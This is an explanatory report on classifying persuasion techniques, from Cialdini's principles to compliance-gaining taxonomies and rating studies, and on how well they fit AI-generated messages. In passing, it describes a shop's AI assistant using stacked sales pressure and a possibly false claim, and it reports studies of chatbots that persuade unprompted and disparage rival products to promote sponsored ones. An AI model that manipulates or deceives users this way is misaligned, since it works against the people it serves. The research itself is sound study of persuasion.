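# Classifying persuasion techniques: influence principles in social psychology and machine learning, and how well they fit AI-generated messages

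## The influence principles and what it means to classify persuasion

A classification of persuasion techniques is a set of named categories, with definitions, into which people or computer programs sort messages that aim to win someone over. The best-known categories come from Robert Cialdini, an American social psychologist at Arizona State University, who set out six principles of influence in his 1984 book *Influence* and later added a seventh. Machine-learning researchers now use his categories, often in altered form, to label text, including text that a large language model (LLM, an AI system that produces writing) has composed. Cialdini arrived at the principles by watching salespeople and fund-raisers at work, so they describe people persuading people. How well they fit messages that no person wrote is a separate matter, and a short example shows where the difficulty starts. A shop's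 AI assistant, with instructions to sell headphones, might write to a customer:

> Most of the sound engineers we hear from have switched to these. You told me sound quality matters most to you, so I've set aside one of our last pairs.

A coder (anyone who assigns labels, human or machine) could call the opening claim social proof, because many others have made the same choice, or authority, because those others are experts. The reminder of what the customer said earlier appeals to the wish to be consistent. The phrase "last pairs" is scarcity. Setting a pair aside is reciprocity, because it is a small favour that invites one in return. The two sentences support five labels, so two coders limited to one label each can disagree without either having misread the message. If no sound engineer ever wrote to the shop, the opening claim is also a lie, but a coder couldn't record that with any of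 the five labels.

Researchers who write their own test lines can avoid the problem by using a separate line for each principle. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how AI shopping assistants respond to sellers' phrases, used lines such as "Only a few left in stock" for scarcity and "A popular choice" for social proof. Text that a model writes freely may combine principles, so its labels depend heavily on the coding rules. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used three LLMs to label 10,600 turns by human persuaders in charity conversations, with one label per turn. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) allowed several principles per message. In *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), four human judges searched 517 AI responses for Cialdini's original six principles, and a principle counted only when at least three judges saw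 it. The headphone message would carry one label under the rule of Petrova and colleagues and as many as five under that of *Belief Cascades*. Under the rule in *Mind What You Ask For*, the count would depend on whether at least three judges considered sound engineers to be authorities.

### Persuasion and compliance

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) draws on the psychological literature to define persuasion as communication that intentionally aims to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Persuasion works through symbols, usually language, and does not coerce. This excludes a robber's demand, as well as influence that nobody intended. Where persuasion becomes manipulation is disputed. The requirement of intention is also hard to apply to AI. When a shop instructs its AI assistant to sell, we can attribute the intention to the shop. But *Spontaneous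 Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with LLMs, found models using persuasive techniques throughout, and it is less clear whose aim those techniques served.

Compliance is narrower. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) defines it as acquiescence to a request, whether explicit, as in a door-to-door collection, or implicit, as in a political advertisement that does not directly ask for a vote. It requires no change of opinion. In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini describe how a Boy Scout offered Cialdini circus tickets at five dollars each and, when he declined, chocolate bars at one dollar each. Cialdini bought two, although he does not like chocolate bars.

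The distinction affects what we can carry over from the older research. Cialdini's principles began as an account of why people say yes to requests. As Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, much of the work on AI persuasion has instead used questionnaires to measure changes of opinion, mostly on social and political issues. A study that applies the principles to an AI's political arguments therefore differs from the older research in both the persuader and the outcome measured.

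### The seven principles

*The Science of Persuasion*, a page on Cialdini's Influence at Work website, defines five principles in one line each. Rhoads and Cialdini define social proof, and the marketing blog ConversionXL quotes Cialdini on unity.

- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to give back what they have received, so a party guest feels that she owes the host an invitation.
- Commitment and consistency: people like to act in line with what they have already said or done, so a patient who writes down his own appointment is likelier to keep it.
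- Social proof: people take what others do as evidence of the right choice, which is why bartenders put a few banknotes in the tip jar before the first customer arrives.
- Authority: people follow credible experts, so patients do more of their exercises when the physiotherapist's diplomas hang on the wall.
- Liking: people prefer to say yes to those they like, and a seller who pays a sincere compliment has a better chance of a sale.
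- Scarcity: people want more of what they can have less of, and sales of Concorde seats took off the day after British Airways announced the end of its London–New York service.
- Unity: people are more open to those with whom they share an identity, so a request from a cousin carries weight that a stranger's does not.

According to Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini's 7th Principle?*, Cialdini declined in 2014 to extend his list of six principles because the important techniques mostly fitted it, but he added unity as a seventh two years later. His website still has the heading "Six* Principles of Persuasion" above a list of seven. Unity is hard to separate from liking. Cialdini puts mere similarity under liking and reserves unity for the categories by which people define themselves, such as family, nationality or religion, but a seller's remark that he comes from the buyer's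 home town could fit either principle. Two AI studies, *Belief Cascades* and *Mind What You Ask For*, cite Cialdini's 2021 work but label only the original six principles, so an appeal to shared identity has to be labelled as liking or left unlabelled.

Social proof is also called "social validation" in Rhoads and Cialdini and "consensus" elsewhere. These differences in name are harmless once the reader knows them, but finer divisions between categories matter more. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses a list of 42 categories, five of which roughly cover authority and social proof: expert endorsement (support from a domain expert), authority endorsement (support from a major newspaper, for example), non-expert testimonial (the word of one satisfied customer), social proof (what most people do), and injunctive norm (what one's family or community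 expects). The sound engineers example would still be hard to classify under this list, because the engineers are both experts and a majority.

### Principle, technique, strategy and mechanism

Some lists seem to disagree only because they classify different kinds of thing. A principle is a broad psychological tendency that persuaders can use, and a technique is a specific move in a message or conversation. The Boy Scout used the door-in-the-face technique, which means asking for something large, accepting the refusal, then asking for something smaller. Rhoads and Cialdini identify reciprocity as the principle behind it. The mechanism is the process in the recipient that makes the technique work, in this case a felt obligation to return the scout's concession. A strategy is a group of techniques that serve one larger aim, such as making a product's rivals look dull. Many studies use "strategy"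 for any label. Salvi and colleagues, for instance, list eleven "strategies" that are techniques as defined here. They sort these into two groups, promotion and disparagement, which are closer to strategies.

Suppose a charity worker asks a passer-by to sign a petition and, once she has signed, asks her for money. A coder using Cialdini's list would label this "commitment and consistency", while a coder using a list of techniques would label it "foot-in-the-door", the name for following a small request with a larger one. They would choose different labels even though they agree about what happened. Petrova and colleagues include both labels in a single list of 41, so this could happen even when two coders use the same codebook.

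Other disagreements are real. Petrova and colleagues place door-in-the-face under commitment and consistency, whereas Rhoads and Cialdini derive it from reciprocity. Classifying at a different level doesn't reconcile the two, because they imply different explanations of why the technique works. Sometimes one word is used for two different categories. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) has eight labels, and its "commitment" means that the persuader declares his own intentions or justifies his own earlier decisions. That label would cover "I bought a pair myself" but not "You told me sound quality matters most to you", which is a textbook appeal to consistency in Cialdini's sense.

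A label also does not establish why a message persuades. Rhoads and Cialdini trace scarcity to two sources: people treat rarity as a clue to quality, and they resist losing their freedom to choose, a response psychologists call reactance. In the that's-not-all technique, a seller names a price and improves the offer before the customer can answer. Cialdini and Goldstein's review gives at least three possible explanations for its effect. The customer may feel obliged to return the seller's generosity, the opening price may shift the standard by which she judges the better one, or she may respond without much thought to what looks like a bargain. The seller's words would be the same in each case. The review also reports that the technique backfires when the opening request is too demanding. A shifted standard can explain this, since an extreme price may provoke a refusal before the better offer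 comes, but the bargain explanation alone does not predict it.

### Four questions about transfer

A taxonomy is a set of categories with definitions and rules for sorting messages into them. It transfers to AI-generated messages if it works on them as it was meant to work on human ones. This depends on its coverage, reliability and predictive value, and on whether the mechanism is the same for both kinds of message. Success on one of these criteria guarantees little about the others.

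Coverage is how much of the persuasion in messages the categories capture. The clearest gap in Cialdini's seven principles is argument. They have no category for a good reason or a relevant statistic, yet *Spontaneous Persuasion* found that logical appeals and evidence were the most common techniques in LLM replies. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-made advertisements for authority, consensus and scarcity, and added "cognition", an appeal to rational thinking and product features. Salvi and colleagues found a different gap when they had chatbots promote sponsored books. The models also hedged about the other books or described them flatly, and the researchers had to create disparagement categories because existing frameworks did not cover this. Two coders using Cialdini's list could agree perfectly that a flat description contains none of his principles,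 and both would miss one of the two techniques that best predicted which book the customer chose.

Reliability is how far different coders give the same message the same label. Raw percentages flatter coders when a category is rare, because they will mostly agree that it is absent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 messages, each marks 10 as scarcity, and they agree on 5 of them:

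| | Coder B: scarcity | Coder B: not scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: scarcity | 5 | 5 |
| Coder A: not scarcity | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 messages, so raw agreement is 90%. Had each scattered 10 scarcity labels at random, they would agree on "scarcity" for 1% of messages (0.1 × 0.1) and on "not scarcity" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes chance agreement 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

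kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each coder had marked 50 messages and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

Researchers often report a classifier's F1 score, which compares its labels for a category with labels they accept as correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of true cases the classifier finds and the share of its positive labels that are correct, so it is high only when both shares are high.

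In the study by Salvi and colleagues, two human coders reached an average kappa of 0.87 on 11 techniques. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, three LLMs applied 41 labels, and kappa for each pair of models was between 0.38 and 0.54. Merging the labels into 11 broader categories raised the range only to between 0.44 and 0.62, so confusion between a principle and the techniques grouped with it cannot explain all the disagreement.

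Predictive value is how well the labels predict whether people are persuaded, and it can be high even when reliability is mediocre. In the charity conversations, people donated in 32.7% of those where the main LLM found an attempt to induce guilt and in 56.0% of the rest. The other two models' labels gave almost the same gap, although all three models agreed on guilt in only 16 conversations. The persuaders may have turned to guilt after meeting resistance, so the gap does not show that guilt put donors off. Labels can also have little predictive value when coders agree well. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots praised sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language so consistently that the label had no significant association with the customer's choice. This is weak evidence that superlatives are ineffective, because there were few conversations without them for comparison.

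Sameness of mechanism is the hardest of the four to check, because the process happens in the recipient and the text does not reveal it. Coders might agree that "I've set aside one of our last pairs" is reciprocity, and the line might sell headphones, even though the customer feels no debt to a program and only fears missing out. The shop would then sell just as many with the stock warning alone. Some older evidence suggests that machines can trigger the human process. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a 1996 experiment in which students at Boston University kept a commitment to a computer almost as consistently as one to another person. This gives some support for consistency, where much of the pressure comes from a person's view of herself. It gives less support for reciprocity or unity, which depend on having someone to owe or to belong with.

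## How psychologists, communication researchers and marketers built their lists

Cialdini took his categories from people who persuade for a living. In *Influence*, he describes interviewing them and what he calls their natural enemies, such as fraud-squad officers and consumer agencies. He also read the manuals that sellers use to pass on their techniques. Most often, he joined the persuaders undercover. Mortensen and Cialdini mention in *Full-Cycle Social Psychology for Theory and Application* that he trained to sell cars on a lot, photography over the phone and vacuum cleaners door to door.

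Other researchers started from a theory of power, from what people said they would do, or from earlier lists.

### Watching persuaders at work

Rhoads and Cialdini count sellers' habits as evidence because of a selection effect. Sellers whose income depends on people saying yes will drop a procedure that fails, or go out of business, while a procedure that works is kept and taught to trainees. Over many years and trades, the strongest and most adaptable procedures should accumulate. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that sellers can tell which of their habits earned the sale. A seller who always compliments the customer and always offers a discount will keep doing both, even if only the discount matters. Selection also favours whatever closes a sale, whether or not the customer later thinks it was a good purchase. And it is no reason to expect an LLM's phrasing to work unless someone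 has trained or tested the model on actual sales.

The techniques came from the field, but the principles only partly did. Mortensen and Cialdini remark that people who use a technique usually care whether it works, not why. To find out why, they recommend a "full cycle" of research, in which researchers notice a strong effect in daily life, look for a theory that could explain it, test the theory by experiment, then return to the field to see whether persuaders use the technique in the form the experiments support.

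Their example is door-in-the-face. In a class on foot-in-the-door, a student offered what she thought was an example of it. A friend had asked to borrow $25 and she had refused; he then asked for $15 and she agreed, although she said she could not afford that either. Foot-in-the-door begins with the small request, so she had the order reversed, but the second request still worked. Consistency could not explain why, because a person who wants to be consistent after refusing will refuse again. The researchers suspected reciprocity, because the friend had made a concession and she owed him one in return.

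They tested this by removing parts of the concession. Compliance did not rise when people heard the large request without having to reject it, when the second request was as large as the first, or when a different person made the second request. These results are consistent with people feeling indebted to someone who has just made a concession, and they count against Petrova and colleagues' classification of the technique under commitment and consistency. When Cialdini returned to the field, he found that persuaders used the effective sequence more often than the variants that had failed in the experiments.

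As evidence for the whole list, Rhoads and Cialdini cite a 1995 study of department-store clerks, in which each of the original six principles increased clothing sales when the clerks worked it into their sales technique. They say only that the evidence points to "at least six" principles, so a message that fits none of them doesn't contradict the theory. Such a message is a problem for researchers who use the list as a complete coding scheme, though the list was never meant to be one.

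### Starting from theory, or from what people say they would do

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven divided power into five bases: coercive, reward, legitimate, referent and expert. Raven added informational power in 1965. An employee may agree to work on Saturday because his manager can punish him (coercive) or pay him a bonus (reward), because he accepts her right to ask (legitimate), because he admires her and wants to be like her (referent), or because he trusts her knowledge of the job (expert). With informational power, her explanation of why the work cannot wait is enough alone to convince him.

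These categories describe relationships, so a coder who sees only the words "Could you come in on Saturday?" cannot tell which of the original five the request rests on. In 1967, Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt used the scheme to derive 16 compliance-gaining techniques, which came closer to describing messages.

Aristotle's division is much older and coarser. He distinguished *ethos* (the character of the speaker), *pathos* (the emotions of the audience) and *logos* (reason and evidence). Nearly any persuasive message fits at least one of these categories, but often it fits more than one. A warning that only two pairs of headphones remain could be pathos if it works by alarming the customer, or logos if she has good reason to want to know.

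Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, call this theory-first route deductive. The inductive route is to collect techniques from people. For example, the psychologist David Buss gathered 82 acts of influence and reduced them to 12 groups using factor analysis, which finds items that tend to go together. *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) argued that inductive taxonomies are more valid and reliable than deductive ones.

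Categories drawn from people's own answers are likely to fit the way people talk, but the situations researchers choose can affect which categories appear. When communication researchers had people write down and sort what they would say in three situations, the answers fell into direct-rational, manipulation, exchange and threat strategies. A further category, claims of expertise, emerged only for a situation that involved negotiating, so the list would have lacked it if the researchers had left that situation out.

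People may also be unwilling to report some of the techniques they use. Few would probably admit to flattering friends before asking them for money. Cialdini avoided this problem by working undercover, but he mainly observed trades that involved selling.

Muir and colleagues collected techniques from both theoretical and data-driven publications, kept those that appeared in several kinds of conversation, and grouped 42 of them under seven strategies.

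### What marketers' lists classify

Lists from marketing practice often describe a persuader's manoeuvres. NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre, has published a *Taxonomy of Influence Strategies* with 23 "plays", which one of its developers first proposed in an earlier work, *The Elements of Influence*. The developers observed the plays in sales, marketing, the media, politics and the military. A play is a move that positions the persuader or repositions a rival, so the list concerns the persuader's plan more than the audience's feelings. In this report's terms, most plays are closer to strategies than to principles.

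The centre compares the taxonomy to the periodic table and claims that combinations of the plays can explain every advertisement, legal argument and sales pitch, and any effort "to position, reposition, de-position, prod, persuade or simply communicate". That is a far larger claim than Rhoads and Cialdini's "at least six". It is also hard to test, because if every utterance must contain some play, no message could reveal a gap in the list. Finding a play in a message also wouldn't establish that the message was persuasive, since plain communication contains plays too. The centre's worked example, a map of Russian moves during the 2014 annexation of Crimea, shows that analysts can apply the list to a real campaign, but not that a second group of analysts would draw the same map.

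Advertising researchers also list features of language that can make a message more effective without necessarily changing its information. These include rhyme, rhythm and alliteration, which help an audience remember a slogan, as well as puns and deliberate misspellings. Cialdini's principles don't include any of these features, so a coder using his list could record only a slogan's appeal to popularity even if the slogan succeeded because it rhymed.

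### From more than 820 strategies to 64

By the early 1990s there were so many lists that combining them had become a research project in itself. Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole, communication researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote a manuscript in 1991 that integrated the existing taxonomies. In 1994 they published an article in *Communication Theory* subtitled "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion". According to *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*, a page on the persuasion website Changing Minds, they found more than 820 strategies in the academic literature and reduced them to 64.

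On average, each of the 64 replaced about 13 earlier ones. Many of these were probably the same technique under different names. But merging categories can also erase real differences, and the totals alone do not show how often that happened.

More recent lists have the same difficulties, most obviously overlap, and they show how such disorder arises. Petrova and colleagues began with 45 candidate strategies and cut them to 41 after a pilot showed that several were hard to tell apart, including appeals to morality and appeals to values. Muir and colleagues put "emotional plea" under appeals to emotion but "seek sympathy" under pressure, though a beggar's story could fit either technique.

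Lists also mix criteria. In Muir and colleagues' taxonomy, "threats" describes what a speaker says, "persistence" describes repeated attempts to persuade, and "elicit feelings of guilt" describes the effect on the listener. A fund-raiser who tells someone for the third time that children are going hungry is being persistent, but whether he elicits guilt depends on the listener. Two coders who imagine different listeners may therefore label him differently.

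Some labels are also too loosely defined. Kellermann's strategies include "Equity", "Benefit (Other)" and "This Is The Way Things Are". The sentence "Under the contract, payment is due on Friday" seems to fit the last of these, but from an impatient landlord it could also be a threat. A coder needs a written rule for such cases, preferably with one example that fits the label and one that doesn't.

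Clear names can still be useful in a narrow comparison. *Persuasion strategies for litigators and negotiators*, a thesis at the University of Texas, applied seven of Kellermann's 64 strategies to legal cases. As one would expect, "This Is The Way Things Are" was more frequent in litigation and "Cooperation" in negotiation. The other five showed no significant difference. The small number of strategies used suggests that this comparison did not need the full list.

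Some communication researchers coded the properties of a message instead of assigning it to a single strategy. A coder might record whether the speaker gives a reason, whether he mentions a penalty and who would benefit. However, a set of properties doesn't explain why a message works, and researchers still need a theory to decide which combinations matter.

### Shortcuts and arguments

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (1986) and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, which dates from 1980, both hold that people either analyse the quality of an argument in some depth or rely on simple cues. These theories help explain why Cialdini's list has no place for argument. *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasive Strategies in Good-faith Textual Requests* (2021) draws on both for a set of text labels and links them to Cialdini.

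Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the content of a message. People do more of it when the matter affects them and they have the time and knowledge to judge. An audio technician choosing headphones for daily work will probably compare the specifications, and a weak argument may put her off. Someone who needs a present by this afternoon may settle for "a popular choice". Petty and Cacioppo call careful thinking the central route and reliance on shortcuts like this the peripheral route, and they expect attitudes formed by the central route to last longer. In Chaiken's model, the shortcuts are rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right", and a person can apply one while also weighing the arguments.

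On this view, Cialdini's principles are mostly shortcuts, and good reasons fall outside the list because they persuade in the other way. Scarcity is a clear example. Rhoads and Cialdini describe students at Florida State University who rated their cafeteria food as unsatisfactory. Nine days later, just after learning that a fire would keep them from eating there for several weeks, they rated it significantly higher. The menu and the cooks were the same, so the students had no new reason to think the food was better.

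Reciprocity is harder to describe as a shortcut. Scarcity, authority and social proof all offer a clue to whether a choice is good, but owing someone a favour is no evidence that what they are selling is good. In one experiment that Rhoads and Cialdini report, 52% of people completed a mailed survey that came with a cheque for $5, compared with 23% of those promised $50 afterwards and 21% of those offered no payment. People who simply compared the sums would have preferred the $50. The great majority of those who received the $5 cheque but didn't complete the survey never cashed it. They seem to have understood the obligation and declined both the money and the task, which is more deliberate than the word "shortcut" implies.

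The same words can also work either way. A hurried buyer may take "Most sound engineers use these" as a cue, while a technician who knows what engineers listen for may treat it as evidence. The effect on the technician may last longer.

### The same appeal under three lists

A charity for homeless veterans might write to a past donor, "You gave $20 last winter, and as a fellow veteran I'm asking you to give again, because $20 pays for a night in our shelter."

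| Part of the sentence | Aristotle | Cialdini's seven principles | Muir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave $20 last winter" | no clear place | commitment and consistency | remind of commitments (negotiating) |
| "as a fellow veteran" | ethos | unity | refer to similarities (rapport and liking) |
| "$20 pays for a night in our shelter" | logos | no category | present information or evidence (appeals to logic) |

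Aristotle's list doesn't cover the reminder, and Cialdini's doesn't cover the reason for giving. If the donor gives because he thinks $20 is good value for a night's shelter, researchers using only Cialdini's principles would attribute his gift to consistency or unity, the only labels the message would have. The longest list covers every part but has no separate label for shared identity.

### Short lists and long ones

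A short list is easy to remember, and Cialdini's is also tied to explanations. Someone who believes that door-in-the-face works by reciprocity can predict that it will fail when a stranger makes the second request, and experiments confirmed this. A description of the two requests alone would not have led to that prediction. Short lists can also be applied to many products. Rhoads and Cialdini tell of a frozen-food executive who, having learned that an advertising agency had experience with spinach, wanted to know whether it was whole leaf or chopped. They argue that a persuader gains more from knowing the general laws of human behaviour than from expertise in one product.

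The main argument for a long list is that its categories describe things coders can see. They can check that a small request came before a larger one, but to code a message as "consistency" they have to guess its effect on somebody else. A long list also separates techniques that may have different effects. However, it leaves fewer messages in each category. If 1,000 messages were divided evenly among 64 categories, each would have about 16, too few to say much about whether a technique works, and in practice some categories will have none.

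This may be why long lists tend to shrink once people use them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) started with 50 candidate strategies and ended with 14 categories. But how well a list fits the material may matter more than its length. In *Change My View?* (2026), a study of online debates, researchers used an LLM to help derive a list from the replies. This list formed tighter clusters than one from the social-influence literature and had slightly more predictive power.

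Researchers can also put off the choice. *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection* describes three ways communication researchers analysed the same kind of data: they treated each technique separately, grouped the techniques statistically, or added everything up into a single score. There is a good argument for coding finely and merging later, because fine labels allow all three analyses, while recovering the techniques from coarse labels requires reading the messages again.

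Merged techniques do not necessarily match Cialdini's principles, though. Muir and colleagues put exchanging favours, reminders of commitments and reminders of scarcity under one strategy, negotiating. This grouping is sensible, since all three occur when people bargain, but it combines three of his principles. To compare results with Cialdini's, researchers need the 42 techniques and a separate rule for assigning each to a principle.

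### Whether unity is a principle of its own

Most lists have no separate category for unity. French and Raven's referent power is based on identification with another person, and covers both admiration for a colleague and loyalty to a member of one's own group. Muir and colleagues instead place references to similarity under rapport and liking, and their definition of social proof includes comparison with what an in-group does. A coder using their list can therefore label most appeals to "people like us" without an extra category.

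The best argument for a separate principle is that people may help a member of their group whom they neither like nor owe anything. Some support comes from a survey of Citibank employees in four countries, which Rhoads and Cialdini discuss under reciprocity because they wrote before Cialdini had added unity to his list. The bank ran its branches in much the same way everywhere but hired local staff. The researchers asked how willing employees were to help a colleague who requested it, and found that the main source of obligation differed:

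- In the United States, employees considered what the colleague had recently done for them.
- In China, they considered whether the colleague had a connection to someone in their own unit, especially someone of high rank.
- In Spain, it mattered whether the colleague had a connection to their friends.
- In Germany, it mattered whether the bank's rules required them to help.

The Spanish employees felt loyal to friends whatever their position, while the Chinese employees felt loyal to a group, particularly its senior members. This difference suggests that group loyalty is not only a form of liking. But the Chinese employees' attention to rank means that their answers also reflect authority, so even this example of unity is not pure. The survey also recorded only what employees said they were willing to do, not what they did.

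An experiment modelled on a 1971 study that Rhoads and Cialdini describe could separate unity from liking more cleanly. In that study, a man working with the experimenter gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets. Without the gift, people bought more tickets the more they liked him. With it, those who disliked him bought just as many as those who liked him, which is strong evidence that reciprocity does not depend on liking. The equivalent test for unity would vary shared identity and liking independently. If people helped a disliked cousin as much as a favourite one, and helped both more than an equally likeable stranger, that would justify listing unity as a separate principle.

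The boundary between unity and social proof has been tested more directly. Mortensen and Cialdini report experiments in which hotels varied the signs asking guests to reuse their towels, and housekeeping staff recorded whether they did. Signs about what other guests did worked better than the usual environmental appeal. The most effective signs referred to earlier guests in the same room, rather than guests of the same gender, the group with which people identified most. If social proof depended on shared identity, the same-gender signs should have worked better. This is a good reason to keep social proof and unity separate, but it is weaker evidence of how well unity works, because the signs reported what a group did and nobody asked for help as a fellow member.

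## How ordinary people rate and group the techniques

The hotel experiments tested a boundary that Cialdini himself had drawn between two principles. Other researchers have based the boundaries on public opinion, asking people to rate many techniques and using statistics to see which ones went together. They usually use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between answers. If people who say they would flatter a friend also tend to say they would do him a favour first, the two techniques may share a factor. The researcher still decides how many factors to keep and what to call them.

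### Sixteen techniques or one scale

After deriving their 16 techniques from theory, Marwell and Schmitt wrote a message for each technique in each of four situations. They then asked 608 undergraduates how likely they would be to use each of the 64 messages. Their analysis produced five factors, which fell into two broad groups, positive and negative messages.

In *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, Boster (1977) reanalysed the same answers and converted the averages to a scale from 0 (would not use) to 100 (would use). The examples in this table are illustrations, all about a father who wants his son to study.

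| Technique | What the father might say or do | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Positive expertise | "Good marks lead to good jobs." | 72 |
| Liking | He is friendly and helpful, then asks. | 62 |
| Negative expertise | "Bad marks lead to bad jobs." | 53 |
| Positive altercasting | "A mature boy would study." | 52 |
| Positive self-feeling | "You'll be pleased with yourself if you do." | 44 |
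| Positive esteem | "Your friends will admire you." | 40 |
| Pre-giving | He buys his son a bicycle, then asks. | 40 |
| Promise | "Study and I'll buy you a bicycle." | 38 |
| Altruism | "I need this badly, so do it for me." | 30 |
| Moral appeal | "It's wrong to waste your talent." | 28 |
| Negative self-feeling | "You'll be ashamed of yourself if you don't." | 26 |
| Debt | "After all I've done, you owe me this." | 25 |
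| Negative esteem | "Your grandparents will think less of you." | 21 |
| Negative altercasting | "Only a lazy boy would refuse." | 20 |
| Aversive stimulation | He nags until his son gives in. | 18 |
| Threat | "Study or I'll sell your bicycle." | 17 |

Boster argued that Marwell and Schmitt had misread their factors. Correlations between people's answers show how persuaders differ, while finding out which techniques are alike requires analyzing the messages themselves. He also thought that persuaders differed only in how strict their consciences were. In his model, a persuader predicts how the listener will feel about a message and uses it if that feeling is positive enough to satisfy the persuader's conscience, and everyone ranks the messages in roughly the same order.

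A single scale like this can still produce several factors. In an arithmetic test, easy questions separate weak pupils from average ones, and hard questions separate average pupils from strong ones. Answers to easy questions therefore correlate best with answers to other easy questions, and a factor analysis may find two abilities where there is only one. Boster's results fit this explanation well. When he extracted two factors, one contained exactly the top eight techniques in the table and the other the bottom eight. Negative expertise, a warning about bad consequences, was grouped with friendliness and promises. That makes little sense by content, but a single scale would predict it because many people are willing to use negative expertise. Students who would use many techniques from one half also tended to use many from the other (the correlation was 0.71).

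Cialdini would class both pre-giving and debt as reciprocity, but pre-giving is in the upper half and debt in the lower, perhaps because a gift leaves the obligation unspoken. The particular messages may also have contributed to the split. In a follow-up by Miller and colleagues, with 168 respondents and newly written messages, the two techniques scored about the same and belonged to one factor.

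Threats changed even more, from 17 in the first study to 46 in the second. Boster attributes this to the breadth of "threat", which covers everything from "I won't fix dinner tonight" to "I want a divorce", so the average depends on which threats the researchers write. Promise and altruism also shifted a good deal, while the other 13 techniques kept much the same order. Even when two coders agree that a message is a threat, a study that counts labels can't infer much from that label about how a listener would take the message.

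Buss's 12 groups of influence acts were drawn from close relationships, and Muir and colleagues point out that he did not intend them as a universal taxonomy. A list of ways couples influence each other is unlikely to produce a factor for expert endorsement.

### Ratings from the listener's side

Marwell and Schmitt's students imagined themselves as persuaders, but Muir and colleagues wanted the view of the person being persuaded. To build their taxonomy, they screened 2,129 records from three databases and drew the 42 techniques from 34 articles.

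Before collecting ratings, two members of the team used the seven strategies to label 495 utterances from 12 transcripts, which included negotiations, appeals for charity and online grooming. They agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect) and found no major gaps in the strategies. These results are encouraging, but both coders already knew the taxonomy well and had only seven broad labels to apply, not 42 narrow ones. They could also label the one transcript that contained no persuasion, so the strategies, like NATO StratCom COE's plays, have the weakness of fitting non-persuasive messages too.

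In the main study, 164 adults in the UK rated 40 techniques. Two others were left out because people in a pilot had not understood them. Participants imagined that someone wanted them to do something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money, working for nothing or stealing from an employer. They placed each technique on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). On separate seven-point scales, they rated how harmful the technique was, how well it would work on them, how much choice they would have, and how hidden the speaker's intentions would be. On the first scale, giving logical reasons scored closest to persuasion, at 1.92, and threats scored closest to coercion, at 6.60.

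A cluster analysis then sorted the individual ratings into groups using three of the scales: persuasion to coercion, harm, and hiddenness. The best fit was two groups, which the researchers named "persuasion" and "manipulative-coercion". Eighteen techniques fell mainly into the first and 12 into the second, while 10, including emotional pleas and promises of rewards, did not clearly belong to either. Manipulation did not form a separate group, although philosophers usually distinguish it from coercion.

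The middle of the scale is also hard to interpret. Making a request averaged 3.52, close to "manipulation", but its ratings varied more than any other technique's and split almost evenly between the two groups. Probably few people think asking for something is mildly manipulative. Some may have pictured a polite question and others an order they could not refuse.

### Single principles with mixed ratings

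If Cialdini's principles were also the categories by which listeners judge techniques, those based on the same principle should get similar ratings. Often they did not:

| Principle | Technique | Rating | Technique | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Exchanging favours | 3.33 | Making the listener feel indebted | 4.86 |
| Social proof | Referring to social norms | 3.50 | Applying peer pressure | 4.87 |
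| Authority | Referring to one's own credentials | 3.04 | Referring to a superior | 4.76 |

In each row, the technique on the right belongs to the manipulative-coercive group and the one on the left does not. Cialdini's principles are meant to explain why people comply, not whether they mind, so these gaps do not refute them. Reciprocity, for example, may be at work whether a person returns a favour gladly or resentfully. For authority, however, the gap may reflect two mechanisms that Cialdini puts under one label. In French and Raven's terms, credentials rest on expert power, while a superior's orders rest on legitimate power.

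The names may also explain some of the difference. Participants read descriptions of techniques, not actual messages, and "peer pressure" sounds worse than "social norms". The sentence "Everyone else in the office has contributed" could be an example of either, so a coder who saw only that sentence could confidently choose social proof but would have to guess which of the two ratings applied.

The ratings also don't match Muir and colleagues' own strategies. Within "negotiating", exchanging favours had no clear group, while reminders of scarcity were rated as persuasion and reminders of commitments as manipulative-coercive. "Seek sympathy" comes under "pressure", but most people's ratings put it with persuasion. The strategies group techniques by what the speaker is doing, so measuring how unwelcome a message is requires looking at the individual techniques.

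### Friendly techniques and hidden intentions

Participants in Muir and colleagues' study thought the speaker's intentions would be most hidden when he was friendly and helpful (5.06 out of 7), used humour (4.75) or disclosed something personal (4.59), and much less hidden when he made threats (1.71). The researchers had expected the opposite, because theorists usually describe persuasion as open and manipulation as concealed.

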